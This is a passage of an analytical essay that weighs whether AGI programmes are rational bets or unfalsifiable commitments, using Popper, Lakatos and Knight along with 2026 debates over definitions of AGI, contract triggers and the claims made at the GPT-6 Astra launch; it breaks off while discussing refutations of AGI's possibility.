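# Is the Pursuit of AGI a Rational Bet or an Unfalsifiable Commitment?

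## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. Researchers and companies disagree about the exact threshold, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to build AGI, or something close to it under another name. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the mission "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as restated in Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the term "transformative AI" instead. Google DeepMind and Meta are pursuing similarly broad systems. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term "AGI" has steered trillions of dollars in investment.

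An AGI programme is a lab's sustained effort to build AGI, including its methods, its spending and the reasons it gives. Defenders call such a programme a reasonable bet under uncertainty. *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's document on how it wants its models to behave, describes building a technology the company considers potentially dangerous as "a calculated bet", on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Critics answer that the programme is not a bet, because no result could count against the labs.

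The question is about the decision to aim at AGI. A company could sell useful AI software without that aim, so the software's usefulness is relevant to the question but does not settle it.

### What the systems can do

As of December 2026, the leading systems work as agents that operate the software needed to reach a goal set by the user. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, uses browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop programs much as a person does and produces finished documents. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the model can lay out a printed circuit board, build a three-dimensional city scene and draft a tax return from a wage statement. It helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers and set records on several tests in biology, chemistry,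 medicine and physics. It is also the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic, Meta and Google updated their own leading models in the same week.

It is less clear whether this amounts to AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached it, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who began advocating for AGI in the 1990s, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

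### Bets and commitments

To make a bet, someone states an outcome, puts up a stake, accepts odds, and agrees on a way to settle it. Ten pounds on a named horse at five to one is a bet because a judge at the finishing line will decide whether the horse won. A bet is rational if the possible gain justifies the stake at those odds, given the other uses for the money.

The stake in an AGI programme is easy to see, and OpenAI's 2018 charter also supplies an outcome: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A jury could conceivably settle whether this had happened by going through a list of occupations. But OpenAI no longer seems to treat the word that way. At the Astra launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring success, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once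 had in an agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who relays the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too quick, since an offhand answer at a press briefing is weak evidence of company doctrine. But the loss of the trigger matters because, while the contract depended on the term, two companies with money at stake had a reason to care whether a declaration was correct. Euronews (2026) noted a related shift in April, when OpenAI published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter had.

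A commitment is unfalsifiable when no outcome would count against it. A lab would have such a commitment if it treated every strong model as proof that its approach works and every weak one as proof that it needs more computing power, and chose a more distant goal whenever someone announced that it had reached the current one. No result could prove that lab wrong. Whether any real lab behaves this way is a question of fact, and answering it requires some ideas from the philosophy of science and economics, where people have debated similar cases for about a century.

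### Popper and falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher who made the idea famous, traced it to Vienna in 1919. He recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child (Popper 1957, in *Science*). Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any case. On that theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save one both suffer from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue.

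Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced, an effect that astronomers could photograph during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no displacement, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain outcomes, that it is better the more it rules out, and that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction. Testability is therefore a matter of degree. A forecast that a named system will complete a given share of a fixed set of tasks by a given date is much more testable than a forecast that AI "will transform work", which rules out almost nothing.

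Popper saw two ways for a theory to escape refutation. Adler's psychological theory had never ruled out any observation. Marx's theory of history had made testable predictions, but when they failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed again. In the second case the fault lies with the people who hold the theory, which makes "unfalsifiable" an ambiguous charge. It can mean that a claim has no observable consequences, or that its holders will not accept any observation as refuting it. The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos, a critic of Popper, emphasized this distinction. On his reading of Popper's criterion in *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), a theory counts as scientific if its holders are prepared to specify in advance an observation that would make them give it up, so the criterion classifies methods rather than theories.

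An unfalsifiable claim is not necessarily false. Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was of considerable importance and might one day become part of a testable psychology.

### Lakatos and research programmes

The difficulty with Popper's test is that predictions almost never come from one claim alone. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, set out the logic, which goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Let T be a theory, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions needed to get a prediction out of it, and O the predicted observation:

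- If T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore not T, or not A₁, or not A₂, or … or not Aₙ.

The failed prediction shows that something on the list is wrong, but not which item. If a lab's new model disappoints, the cause may be the whole approach, the training data, or a bug.

Lakatos built his account on this gap. He proposed judging research programmes over time, where a research programme is a series of theories that share core assumptions. The programme's hard core is the set of assumptions that its members will not give up. The protective belt around it consists of auxiliary assumptions, which members revise when predictions fail. In the Newtonian programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what will appear in the night sky, an astronomer also needs the positions, masses and speeds of actual bodies, which belong to the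 belt.

The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of a successful revision to a theory's protective belt. By the early nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws and the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the laws and proposed that there was another planet. Le Verrier calculated where it would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it within about a degree of that position. The encyclopedia article *Lakatos, Imre* contrasts this with Philip Gosse's claim that God created the rocks with fossils already in them. Gosse's revision also protected his core belief, but it made no new prediction that anyone could test.

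A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts that are then confirmed, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two conditions for being progressive: each new theory in the series must predict something unexpected, and some of those predictions must come true. A prediction is unexpected if neither the programme's rivals nor common sense would predict the same thing.

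The verdict can be hard to reach at the time, as it was with Mercury. Its orbit also deviated, and Le Verrier again proposed a hidden planet, but nobody found one. Astronomers still kept Newton's theory for decades, until Einstein's replaced it, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep Newton's. The two rescues were alike in form, and astronomers could tell them apart only by later observations.

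Lakatos wrote about theories, and an AGI programme is an attempt to build something, so his terms apply to it only by analogy. Doerig and colleagues have already applied them to the use of artificial neural networks (the technology behind present AI systems) as models of the brain. Small, deliberate changes to an image can fool such networks but not people. A strict follower of Popper would call the models refuted, but Doerig and colleagues treat the failure as a clue to a mechanism that better models will need. They call the field "highly progressive", though they work in it themselves. For an AI lab, the hard core might be the conviction that training neural networks can lead to general intelligence, with the choice of design, data and training method in the protective belt.

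Lakatos held that young research programmes may need decades before they succeed, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one as long as its record stays public. An observer can use his criteria to assess a programme's progress, but they set no deadline for a company to stop funding it.

### Acceptance and pursuit

Scientists often work on ideas that they do not believe. The American philosopher Larry Laudan therefore distinguished acceptance, which means treating a claim as true, from pursuit, which means judging it worth working on. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops the distinction. Acceptance depends on evidence, but an idea can deserve pursuit because it is promising, even before there is much evidence, since getting the evidence is often the purpose of the work. For the same reason, several rival ideas can deserve pursuit at once.

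Pursuit has a standard of its own, however, and the standard is economic. In its simplest form, suppose that a project has n possible results, that result i has probability pᵢ and value vᵢ, and that the project costs c. It is worth pursuing if

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ > c

and no other use of the same resources does better. Duerr and Fischer doubt that the weighing often reduces to arithmetic, and they leave it to the considered judgement of people who know the field. Their clearest case is the search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted decades earlier. Before its discovery in 2012, physicists expected the collisions at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether they confirmed the particle or excluded it.

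A defender of the labs could make the same argument, because systems that fall short of AGI are useful too. But the parallel is loose, because the physicists could say beforehand what a negative result would look like and what it would teach them. It is much less clear what would count as a negative result for an AGI programme.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The inequality above requires probabilities, which may not be available. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, from the shape of a die or from long records. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too singular to have such records. Policy analysts later extended the idea to deep uncertainty, in which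 people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that connects actions to results, or the value of the results.

AGI meets every part of the extended description. There are no past successes from which to estimate how often AGI programmes succeed. Researchers disagree about how present methods relate to general intelligence, and some people expect AGI to bring cures for major diseases while others expect catastrophe.

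The odds may also depend on who is making the bet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, and rejects the comparison to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The argument is plausible, though it favours the decision of Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, to take part in AI development. If it is right, the odds are harder for an outsider to check, because they depend on how careful a particular lab will be.

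### Why the two descriptions are not opposites

"Rational bet" and "unfalsifiable commitment" answer different questions. The first is about whether a project is worth its cost, and the second is about whether anything could refute its central claim. Some projects are both, some are neither, and others are only one or the other.

The search for the Higgs boson was testable and worth pursuing. Newtonian astronomy was also worth pursuing, although its hard core had no observable consequences on its own and its practitioners shielded it from refutation. A perpetual-motion machine is a terrible bet even though an inventor can test it by building it and seeing whether it stops, because the conservation of energy makes it almost certain that it will. Astrology is neither testable nor worth pursuing. Popper complained that astrologers make their prophecies too vague to fail, and centuries of casting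 horoscopes have produced nothing that justifies the effort.

So the labs may be reasonable to pursue AGI even if nothing could refute its possibility, and an enormous possible payoff does not show that they would recognise failure. The two questions are connected because, if nothing can count as failure, an investor has no set point at which to stop, and a stake that looked reasonable as a single payment can grow without limit. Newtonian astronomers could wait a long time because waiting cost little money.

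The same tests apply to sceptics. Musser recounts that each time a machine mastered chess, Go or conversation, the field redrew the line between machine and human intelligence to keep the two apart. A sceptic who does this after every success also holds a position that no result could disprove.

The questions for a judge of the dispute are these:

1. What would count as AGI, and who decides?
2. Which of the labs' claims, and of their critics' claims, could an observation show to be false?
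3. Which predictions about AI progress came true?
4. How did people judge earlier ambitious AI programmes, and were they right?
5. Is it reasonable to pursue a goal whose odds nobody knows?
6. If so, how much money should go into it?
7. Who bears the losses if it goes wrong?
8. What would make a lab stop or change course?

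## What would count as AGI, and who decides

### From a vague goal to a test

A third party can declare a goal met or missed once somebody has fixed the tasks, the threshold for success, the conditions and the judge. In early aviation, for example, "human flight" was a vague ambition, since people had already left the ground in balloons, gliders and short powered hops. In January 1908 Henri Farman won a French prize of 50,000 francs that set a narrower goal. He had to fly a powered aeroplane around a one-kilometre circuit and return to his starting point without touching the ground, while officials of the Aéro-Club de France watched. The sponsors did not have to define flight in general, and a sceptic could have accepted their terms before the attempt.

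Defining AGI requires the same decisions, and they are harder. Cognitive work includes filling in a tax return and calming a frightened patient. The threshold might be an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive. The conditions include how much computing power, which tools, how many attempts and how much human help the system is allowed. The choice of judge matters because a lab that judges its own system has something to gain from the answer.

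Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the requirement into mathematics. A claim that some system A is an AGI has to take the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where T is the family of admissible tasks, μ is a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is a budget of computation, memory, data, time and tool use. The system must then satisfy nine conditions. The first is breadth:

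P[Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random from μ

In words, the system must score at least θ on a random task with probability at least 1 − δ. A judge could set θ at the score of a typical professional and δ at 10%, which would let the system fall short on up to one task in ten. The remaining conditions cover abilities such as learning within a task, carrying skills over to new tasks, coping with small disturbances and accurately estimating how likely its answers are to be right.

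Majumdar argues that "A is an AGI" is undefined rather than false if nobody states μ, the mix of tasks. A system can pass on one mix and fail on another. The proof uses extreme mixes, each containing a single task, but the same can happen with realistic ones. A model will look more general on tasks from a software company than on tasks from a nursery school.

Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system as AGI, which is too strong. Suppose the judge tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the system fails on 4%. Its failure rate must then rise by more than six percentage points before it is disqualified. A tiny change can disqualify only a system that barely passed, and the proof itself assumes a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate.

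No computer program can correctly certify AGI for every possible system, but a jury needs to test only one system at a time, on a sample of tasks. If the jury draws 1,000 tasks at random and the system passes about 90% of them, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

Could mathematics choose the tasks, so that people need not argue about them? Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent A as

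Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(A, e), summed over all computable environments e

where V(A, e) is the reward that the agent can expect in environment e, and K(e) is the length of the shortest program that generates e. Simple environments therefore count for more, and human beings do not appear in the formula at all. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. As Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out, a suitable choice of machine makes any software agent optimal by this measure. K is also impossible to compute exactly. So somebody still has to make a choice, and it has moved to a place where few readers would look for it. Bennett's own choice is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which means that it can plan and carry out useful experiments.

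### Four definitions and a 2026 model

Four proposals differ widely on what counts as AGI. The first is OpenAI's 2018 charter. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence.

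| Proposal | Tasks | Threshold | Judge | A leading 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Outperforms humans at most of it, with high autonomy | None named | Unproven, and doubtful if physical work counts |
| *Levels of AGI* | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Five levels, from an unskilled adult to better than everyone | None named | "Emerging" at least; a higher level depends on the choice of tasks |
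| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten cognitive abilities, worth 10% each | A well-educated adult's level in all ten | Anyone who runs the tests | Probably above GPT-5's 57%, and short of 100% if notes do not count as memory |
| Chen and colleagues | The range that people handle | Breadth and depth comparable to a person's | An informed observer | Met |

The charter's definition is ambiguous, although it looks like the easiest to apply because economists already measure work. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations, and the three counts would give different answers. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects that the definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. What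 counts can also change as the technology improves. If software does a job for almost nothing, the job's share of total wages shrinks, and the remaining "economically valuable work" is whatever machines still do badly.

The evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra meets this definition is incomplete. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites OpenAI's reported scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports OpenAI's claim that the model can update customer records, organise calendars and analyse scientific data. Neither the scores nor the list of tasks shows how much of the economy's work Astra does better than people.

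*Levels of AGI* separates how well a system performs from how wide its range of tasks is. Musser gives two examples: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On the DeepMind scale, an "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled adult over a wide range of tasks. A "competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, and the three levels above that require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming every human. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging and no system as competent. Nobody can read Astra's level directly off the scale, because Morris and colleagues left the full set of tasks for others to build. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which is far beyond a median skilled adult, but a score in one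 subject is little evidence of breadth.

Hendrycks and colleagues do supply tests, covering ten abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. These include knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a debatable choice, because a person who couldn't form new memories would lose only a tenth of the total score but could hold few jobs.

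The memory score also exposes a disagreement that more testing will not resolve. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning, or whether it is enough for the model to write things down and read them later. Brockman replied that the mechanism is a detail and that he cares whether the system adapts to its user. He said that notes in a scratchpad had gone further than seemed reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such techniques as workarounds that hide a missing ability. The two sides could therefore agree on how well Astra did a job and still score it differently. A judge would have to decide beforehand whether the system may take notes.

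Chen and colleagues judge AI by the standard we apply to one another. We credit other people with general intelligence based on what they say and do, without requiring them to master every field or avoid all strange mistakes. By that standard, the models of 2025 already qualified, and Astra does so easily. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, reached a similar view in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser notes that language works differently in people, who can lose it through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess.

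Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, has a different objection. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. In Majumdar's notation, this is a dispute about the budget B. Chen and colleagues ask what a system can do, and Bach also asks how much data and computation it consumed. Both tests are reasonable, but a system can pass one and fail the other.

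François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, proposes that AGI will exist when nobody can create a benchmark that is easy for people and impossible for AI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition, which has no fixed list of tasks. Under it, anyone can refute a claim of AGI by producing one such benchmark. Confirming the claim is much harder, since failing to find a benchmark this year does not show that none exists.

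### When money depended on the definition

For several years the meaning of AGI was also a matter of contract. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. This arrangement fitted OpenAI's mission because it would have kept the most powerful systems out of a single investor's hands. It also gave OpenAI a conflict of interest, since the company could free itself from obligations by declaring that it had reached AGI. According to The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the contract would have restructured the partnership on the day of the declaration.

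In 2023 the companies agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to December 2024 press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Profit is much easier to verify than general intelligence, but it is the wrong measure. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, as makers of phones and search engines have done, and a lab that built a fully general system could give it away and earn nothing. The threshold also leaves room for dispute, because what a system "could" generate is a forecast. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reasonably call the clause a "stark departure" from OpenAI's public definition.

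In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, while Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run to 2032 whether or not AGI arrived first. The panel was an improvement because OpenAI would no longer judge its own claim. But the companies did not publish tasks or a threshold for the panel to use, so its members would presumably have had to agree on a definition of AGI before assessing a declaration.

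The companies amended their agreement again, and by the launch of Astra in September 2026 the trigger was gone, so no panel ever had to rule. Siegler remarks that even Microsoft and OpenAI could never agree on a definition, despite its importance to their contract. Both sides probably came to prefer fixed dates and sums, which lawyers can verify. They never publicly specified a task set, a threshold and an independent judge all at once. Since they had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, this is some evidence that specifying a test for AGI is hard. It is weaker evidence that doing so is impossible, because each company may have preferred a vague clause to a precise one that could go against it.

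### The declarations of September 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been moving away from the term for some time. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). He later suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", Windows Central reports. *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, an interview on the technology podcast Sources, appeared on 1 September 2026, two days before the Astra launch. In it he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", as quoted by Information Age, but also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

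Altman still invoked the idea at a preview for important customers, where he predicted that Astra would be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters" and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios (2026). Invention is a different standard from the charter's, because most economically valuable work involves no invention, and a system might make discoveries in mathematics but be unable to run a shop.

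Brockman explained his position most clearly in the long Stratechery interview he gave before the launch. "I would say we're into the AGI era now," he said, and he put the crossing somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. He also predicted that one of these models would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is the most testable of his remarks, since pollsters could ask people for their thresholds and ask again a year later. However, it is a claim about opinion, and people may change their thresholds as they get used to the technology.

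Brockman went further with reporters at the launch, saying "I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic. The AGI Society attributes the quote to the Stratechery interview, but the published transcript does not contain it. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is firmer in its headline than Brockman was, since he left readers to decide for themselves. If each reader judges by a private standard, readers can reach different verdicts, and none of them can prove OpenAI wrong.

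Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Huang's commercial interest does not make his claim false, but he gave no definition of AGI that would let anyone check it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the labs, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

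On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the research community's conference and journal, tried to supply what the executives had left out by comparing Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it must produce something its designers cannot explain. The Coffee Test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test requires a system to do the jobs people do for pay. The society found that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

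The comparison also raises the question of what counts as "the system". Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. As the AGI Society observes, abilities spread over several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. A judge has to decide whether the candidate is a single model, a model with its tools, or everything a company can run at once. An employer may care about everything the company can run, but that is the wrong basis for a claim about Astra.

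Toby Walsh, a sceptic and the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such things probably exist, but finding them would do little to settle whether Astra is an AGI. If one failure disqualifies a system, no human being is generally intelligent either, and eight-year-olds fail at many things that Astra does well. Walsh is more convincing when he says that ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle test on which Astra came close to a perfect score, measures only one part of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also declined to call Astra an AGI.

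Johnson says she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But if the lack of a definition prevents Huang from saying that AGI has arrived, it also prevents anyone else from saying that it has not.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude from the confusion that AI researchers should stop organising their field around AGI. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse.

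The shared term "AGI" makes people appear to share a goal, even when one means an economic substitute for workers and another means a machine that learns like a child. Such vague goals lead to weak science. If a researcher has not said what result would count against a hypothesis, almost any result can pass as progress, and exploratory work looks like a test that the hypothesis has survived. The word "generality" makes this worse because it has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to the variety of data, and most papers that rely on it do not specify which meaning applies. Developers can also use the promise of a general tool to put off deciding what it is for, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare to running up a debt.

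Their other complaints concern values and power. A definition of intelligence includes a view of which abilities are worth having, even when its supporters present it as neutral. Incentives or luck can lead a field to settle on a goal with little merit of its own, as when researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark. And because large models are expensive, a few companies choose the goals, although the systems are supposed to serve everyone and to replace experts whom nobody consulted. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider range of people choose them.

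The two groups of complaints need different remedies. A precise definition would solve many of the problems about knowledge, but it would not address who chose the definition, and it might make a narrow choice harder to change. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the proposal to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues with a serious attempt and admit that they cannot rule out success. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to overcome.

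A defender can reply that vague goals have often guided good work. Doctors had no precise definition of health when they began to vaccinate, and they have none now. The World Health Organization's definition, "complete physical, mental and social well-being", would classify most people as unhealthy most of the time. Engineers worked towards flight before anyone had decided whether a long hop counted. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly accept the point. They mention health as a concept that contains value judgements, and cite the view that disagreement about what privacy means is useful because it lets the concept adapt. Their own fallback goal for the field, supporting and benefiting human beings, is no more precise than AGI.

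This reply does show that a goal need not be precise to be worth pursuing. But medicine progressed through narrower aims that researchers could fail to meet. In a cancer drug trial, for example, investigators decide before they see the data to measure how many patients are alive after five years. Aviation had a similar aim in the one-kilometre circuit that Farman flew. Each aim was worth reaching for its own sake, however people defined health or flight. If AGI works the same way, the aims to examine are the intermediate ones, such as a model that can do a bookkeeper's job at a stated cost and error rate, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. The comparison justifies using a vague word for a direction, but it doesn't support a claim that someone has achieved AGI.

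### When a definition may change

Some definitions of AGI have become easier to satisfy. OpenAI's charter tied AGI to economic work, and eight years later the company's president described a blurry threshold that each person sets individually. Other definitions have become harder to satisfy. Goertzel and the other early advocates treated human-level AGI as an arbitrary point on the way to superintelligence, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence itself, or want to know whether the machine is conscious.

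Whether it is fair to revise a definition of AGI depends on when and why the revision was made. A revision is sound if its author publishes it before the next model's results are known and gives a reason that would apply whatever those results were. Hendrycks and colleagues meet that standard for Astra, since they published their ten abilities almost a year before it appeared. A revision is suspect if its only effect is to turn a known failure into a success, or the reverse.

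In 1981, when no program came close to passing the imitation game, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could in principle pass it by looking up stored replies, with no intelligence at all. Critics of AI stopped treating the game as decisive at about the time that chatbots began to pass it, which looks like a change made to fit the result. Someone who had accepted Block's argument in 1981 was entitled to dismiss the result in 2025, unlike someone who had called the game a fair test until a machine passed it.

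Chess is a less clear case. Many researchers had expected that a program would need something like general intelligence to beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and could do nothing else. People changed their standard after the result, but they did so because it had shown that chess requires less than they had thought. We can adapt Lakatos's rule for theories and accept a late revision if it also commits its author to a new test that a machine could pass. Switching to conversation because chess was too narrow meets this condition, but saying that whatever a machine can do is not real intelligence fails it, since no machine could ever pass.

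People can also cheat without revising a definition, by choosing among old ones once they know the result. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes roughly this charge against Marcus. He helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but in his reply to Huang he used the ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Forrester thinks several of these require something closer to superintelligence. The charge is only partly fair. Marcus and Brundage published their tasks at the end of 2024, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra, but he did have two published standards available and chose the bet. OpenAI has the same freedom, since it has defined AGI both by economically valuable work and as systems "generally smarter than humans". Its president relied on neither definition when he said that the company had reached AGI. Both sides could remove the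 suspicion by naming one standard, with its tasks, threshold, conditions and judge, before the next model comes out.

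## Which of the labs' claims could be shown false

A lab that says "we are building AGI" makes at least four claims: that AGI is possible, that present methods will reach it, that it will arrive by a given date, and that it will be profitable. People can accept some of these and reject others. An investor might believe that AGI is possible but needs a method nobody has invented. An economist might expect it within five years but think its makers will earn little because competitors will copy it.

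| Claim | What would contradict it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | No observation; only a proof, or a well-tested law that excludes it | Any number of failed attempts |
| Present methods will reach it | A stated amount of computing power and data, used up without success | One disappointing model |
| It will come by a given date | The date passes and no system has met the agreed test | A slow year before the date |
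| It will pay | Returns below the cost of the investment by a stated date | A loss-making year before that date |

Every row except the last needs an agreed test for AGI.

Arguments about AGI often go wrong because someone answers one of these claims with evidence about another. When a dated forecast fails, a defender can truthfully say that AGI is still possible, but that doesn't answer a criticism of the date. A lab's large revenues from a coding assistant support the claim about money but show little about whether the same methods lead to AGI.

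### Why failed attempts cannot refute possibility

"AGI is possible" is an existential claim, meaning that it says something exists or can be built, without limiting when or where. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper contrasted such claims with universal ones, of which his best-known example is "all swans are white." *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) explains that no number of white swans proves this claim, but a single black one refutes it. Finding one black swan would verify the existential claim "there is a black swan," but no number of white swans refutes it, because a black one may be on a lake that nobody has searched.

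If A(x) means "x is an AGI, at any time or place", the two sides of the AGI dispute look like this:

- ∃x A(x), "there is an AGI somewhere, at some time". One example verifies it, and no finite search refutes it.
- ∀x ¬A(x), "there is never an AGI anywhere". One example refutes it, and no finite search verifies it.

Critics are right that no observation could refute the claim that AGI is possible, but this is because of the claim's form. No observation could refute the claim that someone can build a better mousetrap, either.

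Existential claims can still be refuted indirectly. Popper pointed out that a law of nature rules things out, which is why physicists can reject perpetual-motion machines without inspecting each one. To refute the possibility of AGI, a sceptic therefore needs a law or a proof that excludes it, and several sceptics have tried to supply one.

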